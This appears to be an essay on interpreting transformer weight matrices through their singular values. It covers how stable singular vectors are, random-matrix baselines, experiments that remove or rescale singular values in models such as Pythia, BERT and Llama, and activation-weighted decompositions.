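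This answers the objection better for the top of the spectrum than for the bottom. If 64 values fall from 10 to 0.6 in equal ratios, each is about 4% smaller than the one before. But Wedin's bound depends on the differences between values, which shrink from about 0.4 at the top to less than 0.03 at the bottom. A disturbance of size 0.1, or 1% of the largest value, could turn the first vector by at most 17 degrees but could mix the last few completely. Millidge and Black also reported that the first few values fall faster than exponentially, which makes the top vectors even more stable. In the MLP matrices the values follow a power law, so the gaps shrink down the ranking there too. Mixing may be one reason their human labellers found the later vectors harder to interpret.

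The singular values of QK matrices can be much closer together. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished analysis, finds that most QK spectra in GPT-2 small are close to what random query and key matrices would produce. The largest of the 64 singular values is typically only about twice the smallest, so neighbouring values differ by about 1% on average. In the robustness tests on Franco and colleagues' toy model, neighbouring targets differed by 12 to 17%. Most GPT-2 heads therefore seem to lack the separation that made alignment work there, except perhaps for a few top pairs. Some heads, mostly in early layers, do have one or two values well above the rest.

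In the same analysis, larger models have more concentrated spectra, with fewer directions accounting for most of the total, which should make their leading vectors more stable. *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* sorts heads from Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, with up to 405 billion parameters, into classes by the shape of their spectra. It finds that the squared singular values in each class, averaged over heads, follow a gamma distribution, in which the largest values are spread out along a tail and most of the others are close together. The shape varies with depth, and layers 33 to 48 of Llama 3.1 405B have unusually light tails. Averages over heads can't show the gaps between singular values in any one head, but the differences between layers suggest that a stability check in one layer may not hold for another.

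Random matrix theory explains why exact ties are so rare. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, studied image classifiers and found that even after training, the gaps between neighbouring singular values follow

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4),

where s is the gap divided by the local average gap. The density is zero at s = 0. Fewer than 1% of gaps are below a tenth of the average, compared with almost 10% if the values fell independently of one another. But this protects the vectors only if the average gap is large compared with the disturbance, and 64 values within a factor of two leave little room.

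A stable spectrum also doesn't imply stable singular vectors. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* reports that the spectrum of a language model's weights, rescaled to a fixed total, settles early in pre-training while the matrices continue to change. This happened in GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with both AdamW and Muon. If a matrix's rescaled singular values stay fixed, the matrix can change only in its overall scale or its singular vectors.

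### Large values and the inputs a model meets

A large singular value means that the matrix has a large effect on inputs along one direction. Whether the model often meets such inputs is a separate matter. Because the output vectors are orthogonal, the average squared length of the output is

E‖Wx‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² E[(vᵢ · x)²].

If the inputs were spread evenly over all directions, their mean square along every input singular vector would be the same, and σᵢ² would rank the pairs correctly. But suppose one pair has a singular value of 10 and inputs with a mean square of 0.01 along its input vector, while another has a singular value of 1 and inputs with a mean square of 4. The first pair contributes 10² × 0.01 = 1 to the average squared output, and the second contributes 1² × 4 = 4.

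Real inputs are spread very unevenly across directions. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) reports that activations inside realistic networks have a very low stable rank, which means a few directions account for much of their total squared length. This helps explain how pairs with small singular values could supply the largest terms in Pythia's attention scores.

The ranking by singular value can still be a useful guide. In Manvi and Tajreen's study of Gemma-2-2B, the leading singular vectors of the attention output matrix in layer 18 each held 10.2% of the layer's actual output on average. The study's default settings divide this matrix into four blocks of columns and take two directions from each, which corresponds to eight vectors of the whole matrix. Eight vectors would together hold about 82% of the output, although the matrix has up to 2,048 singular pairs.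 The exact number of vectors used is uncertain because the program tries several block widths and keeps the best run, but it can't be more than nine, because ten such shares would exceed 100%.

The directions from tiles averaged 38.3% in the same layer, but they overlap, as they did in the MLP matrix, so the two averages aren't comparable. A fair comparison would measure how much of the output each set covers as a whole. Manvi and Tajreen report this coverage for the tiled directions but not for the whole-matrix ones.

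### What random matrices predict

*Small Singular Values Matter* uses random matrices to look for signs of learning without running the model. If an m × n matrix (with m no larger than n) has independent random entries with standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m).

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the singular values of a random matrix are distributed between a lower and an upper limit. Weight matrices start out random, so the paper uses this law as a null hypothesis and interprets singular values outside the limits as evidence of learning.

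The lower limit depends on the matrix's shape. For an MLP matrix of 3,072 by 768, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest before training, and training can push values below that. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so training can't push any value below it.

The tests covered three models: Pythia-410M, Llama 3.1 8B and BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Their query matrices had singular values well above the limit, while their attention output matrices stayed much closer to the random prediction. The MLP matrices of BERT and Pythia had outliers at both ends of the spectrum. In Llama, most of the unusually small singular values in the MLP were in the matrices that read from the residual stream.

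The researchers then compared each input singular vector with the principal components of the activations entering its layer and recorded the highest cosine. In one of BERT's W_in matrices, this cosine exceeded 0.5 for vectors with the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower for those in between. A random vector in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. During Pythia's training, vectors with large singular values began to match the activations within 1,000 updates, while those with small values did so mostly later.

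These results suggest that training shapes some of the small singular values and their vectors, but they are weaker evidence that the vectors are features. A cosine of 0.5 is a loose match, and principal components can mix features too. A high cosine can also come from a match with any component, even one along which the activations hardly vary, so it doesn't show that the model often uses that direction.

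In the earlier study of image classifiers, Thamm and colleagues tested whether the entries of each singular vector looked like draws from a Gaussian. Failing the test was a sign of learning, and only vectors with large singular values failed. In a residual stream, though, this test could miss a learned direction, because a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction also has entries that look Gaussian. Thamm and colleagues similarly warn that if a network learns to copy a network with random weights perfectly, its own weights will still match the prediction for random weights.

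### Removing and rescaling parts of the spectrum

*Small Singular Values Matter* tested importance directly by ranking the singular values of each Pythia matrix and dividing them into ten equal groups. It set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage mostly shrank as the removed values got smaller. In both MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

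Ranking directions by singular value is reliable for the very top directions but can be wrong for the rest. A small singular value may mean that training has weakened the matrix's response to a direction relative to others. If activations along that direction are large, the weakened response can still carry information the model needs.

Another experiment fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the values can be the third most influential of the ten groups. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning works largely through small singular values. The before-and-after comparison doesn't quite establish this, because only a model fine-tuned after the removal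 can learn to compensate for it. The Pythia results also show that small values can matter without fine-tuning.

Directions that training never changed can still be important. In a small image classifier, the researchers froze the first two layers at their random starting weights and trained the rest, reaching 46% accuracy. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers, and accuracy fell to chance. The same removal in a fully trained network lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%. The later layers of the first network had learned to rely on random directions, so singular values that match the prediction for a random matrix may still matter to the network's accuracy.

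*VeFA* (2025), by contrast, argues that directions with small singular values are sensitive to noise and unlikely to encode stable meaning. In the weights of CLIP, GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), the top two-thirds or so of the singular directions account for more than 99% of the summed squared singular values. Individual vectors with small singular values are indeed sensitive to noise, since those values tend to be close together. But the 99% figure doesn't show that the remaining directions are unlikely to encode stable meaning, because it again leaves out the inputs. On average, the squared singular value of a remaining direction is about one fiftieth of that of a top direction, so activations seven times as large along it would make up the difference.

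Attention sinks, for example, depend on weak directions. They are tokens with little relevant content, often the first in a text, that many heads still attend to heavily. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) traces them to signals along the singular vectors with the smallest singular values in the embedding and unembedding matrices. These signals have little direct effect on token scores, so vocabulary projection would tend to miss them.

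Instead of removing singular values, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed how unequal they are. They left the singular vectors alone and replaced each value σ in two of the MLP matrices of every layer with

g(σ/g)^(1+α),

where g is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A negative α flattens the spectrum and a positive one sharpens it. With α = −0.15, a value ten times the mean becomes about seven times the mean.

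In tests on five Llama and Qwen models, flattening the singular values sometimes improved performance, which one might not expect if larger singular values simply marked more useful directions. At α = −0.15, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 32.4% to 55.1% on school maths problems answered without showing its reasoning. On harder maths problems, the same model did best with slight sharpening, but gained only 1.6 points. Luan and colleagues chose the best α after seeing the scores, so small gains like this may be luck. Strong sharpening tended to reduce performance on tasks that need language understanding or deduction.

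### Working with clusters and activations

Deleting one pair from a cluster of equal singular values gives a result that depends on which vectors the software returns for that cluster. Rescaling singular values avoids this problem because equal values receive equal changes.

Where singular values cluster, it's better to report the subspace their vectors span than the individual vectors. For a cluster of output vectors, the sum of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ describes this subspace and is the same whichever orthonormal basis one picks for it. A researcher can then measure how much of a feature's squared length lies inside the subspace. For a random direction in a 768-dimensional stream, a 20-dimensional subspace would contain about 2.6% on average. To decide where a cluster ends, one can compare the gaps between singular values with how much the matrix changes between two late training checkpoints,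 or when its weights are rounded.

We can also choose better axes within a cluster of nearly equal singular values. For example, we could use varimax to find output axes with sparse token scores, then apply the same rotation to the input axes. This keeps inputs and outputs paired one to one, with a small error when the singular values aren't exactly equal.

To judge importance, researchers can weight the matrix by the activations before decomposing it. If C is the average of xxᵀ over real inputs, the SVD of WC^(1/2) ranks output directions by how large W's outputs are along them on those inputs. In the earlier example, if the input singular vectors are also eigenvectors of C, the singular values of 10 and 1 become 1 and 2, and the order reverses. Keeping the top k terms of the weighted SVD gives the smallest average squared error on real inputs of any rank-k approximation. The weighting is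 equivalent to using a different inner product on the input side, so it can change the directions as well as their order.

Activation size is still an imperfect measure of importance. A component that is the same for every token can be very large but adds only a constant to the output, so it helps to subtract the average activation first. Some of a layer's output may also have no effect on later layers, so weighting by activations can narrow down the candidates for causal tests but can't replace them.
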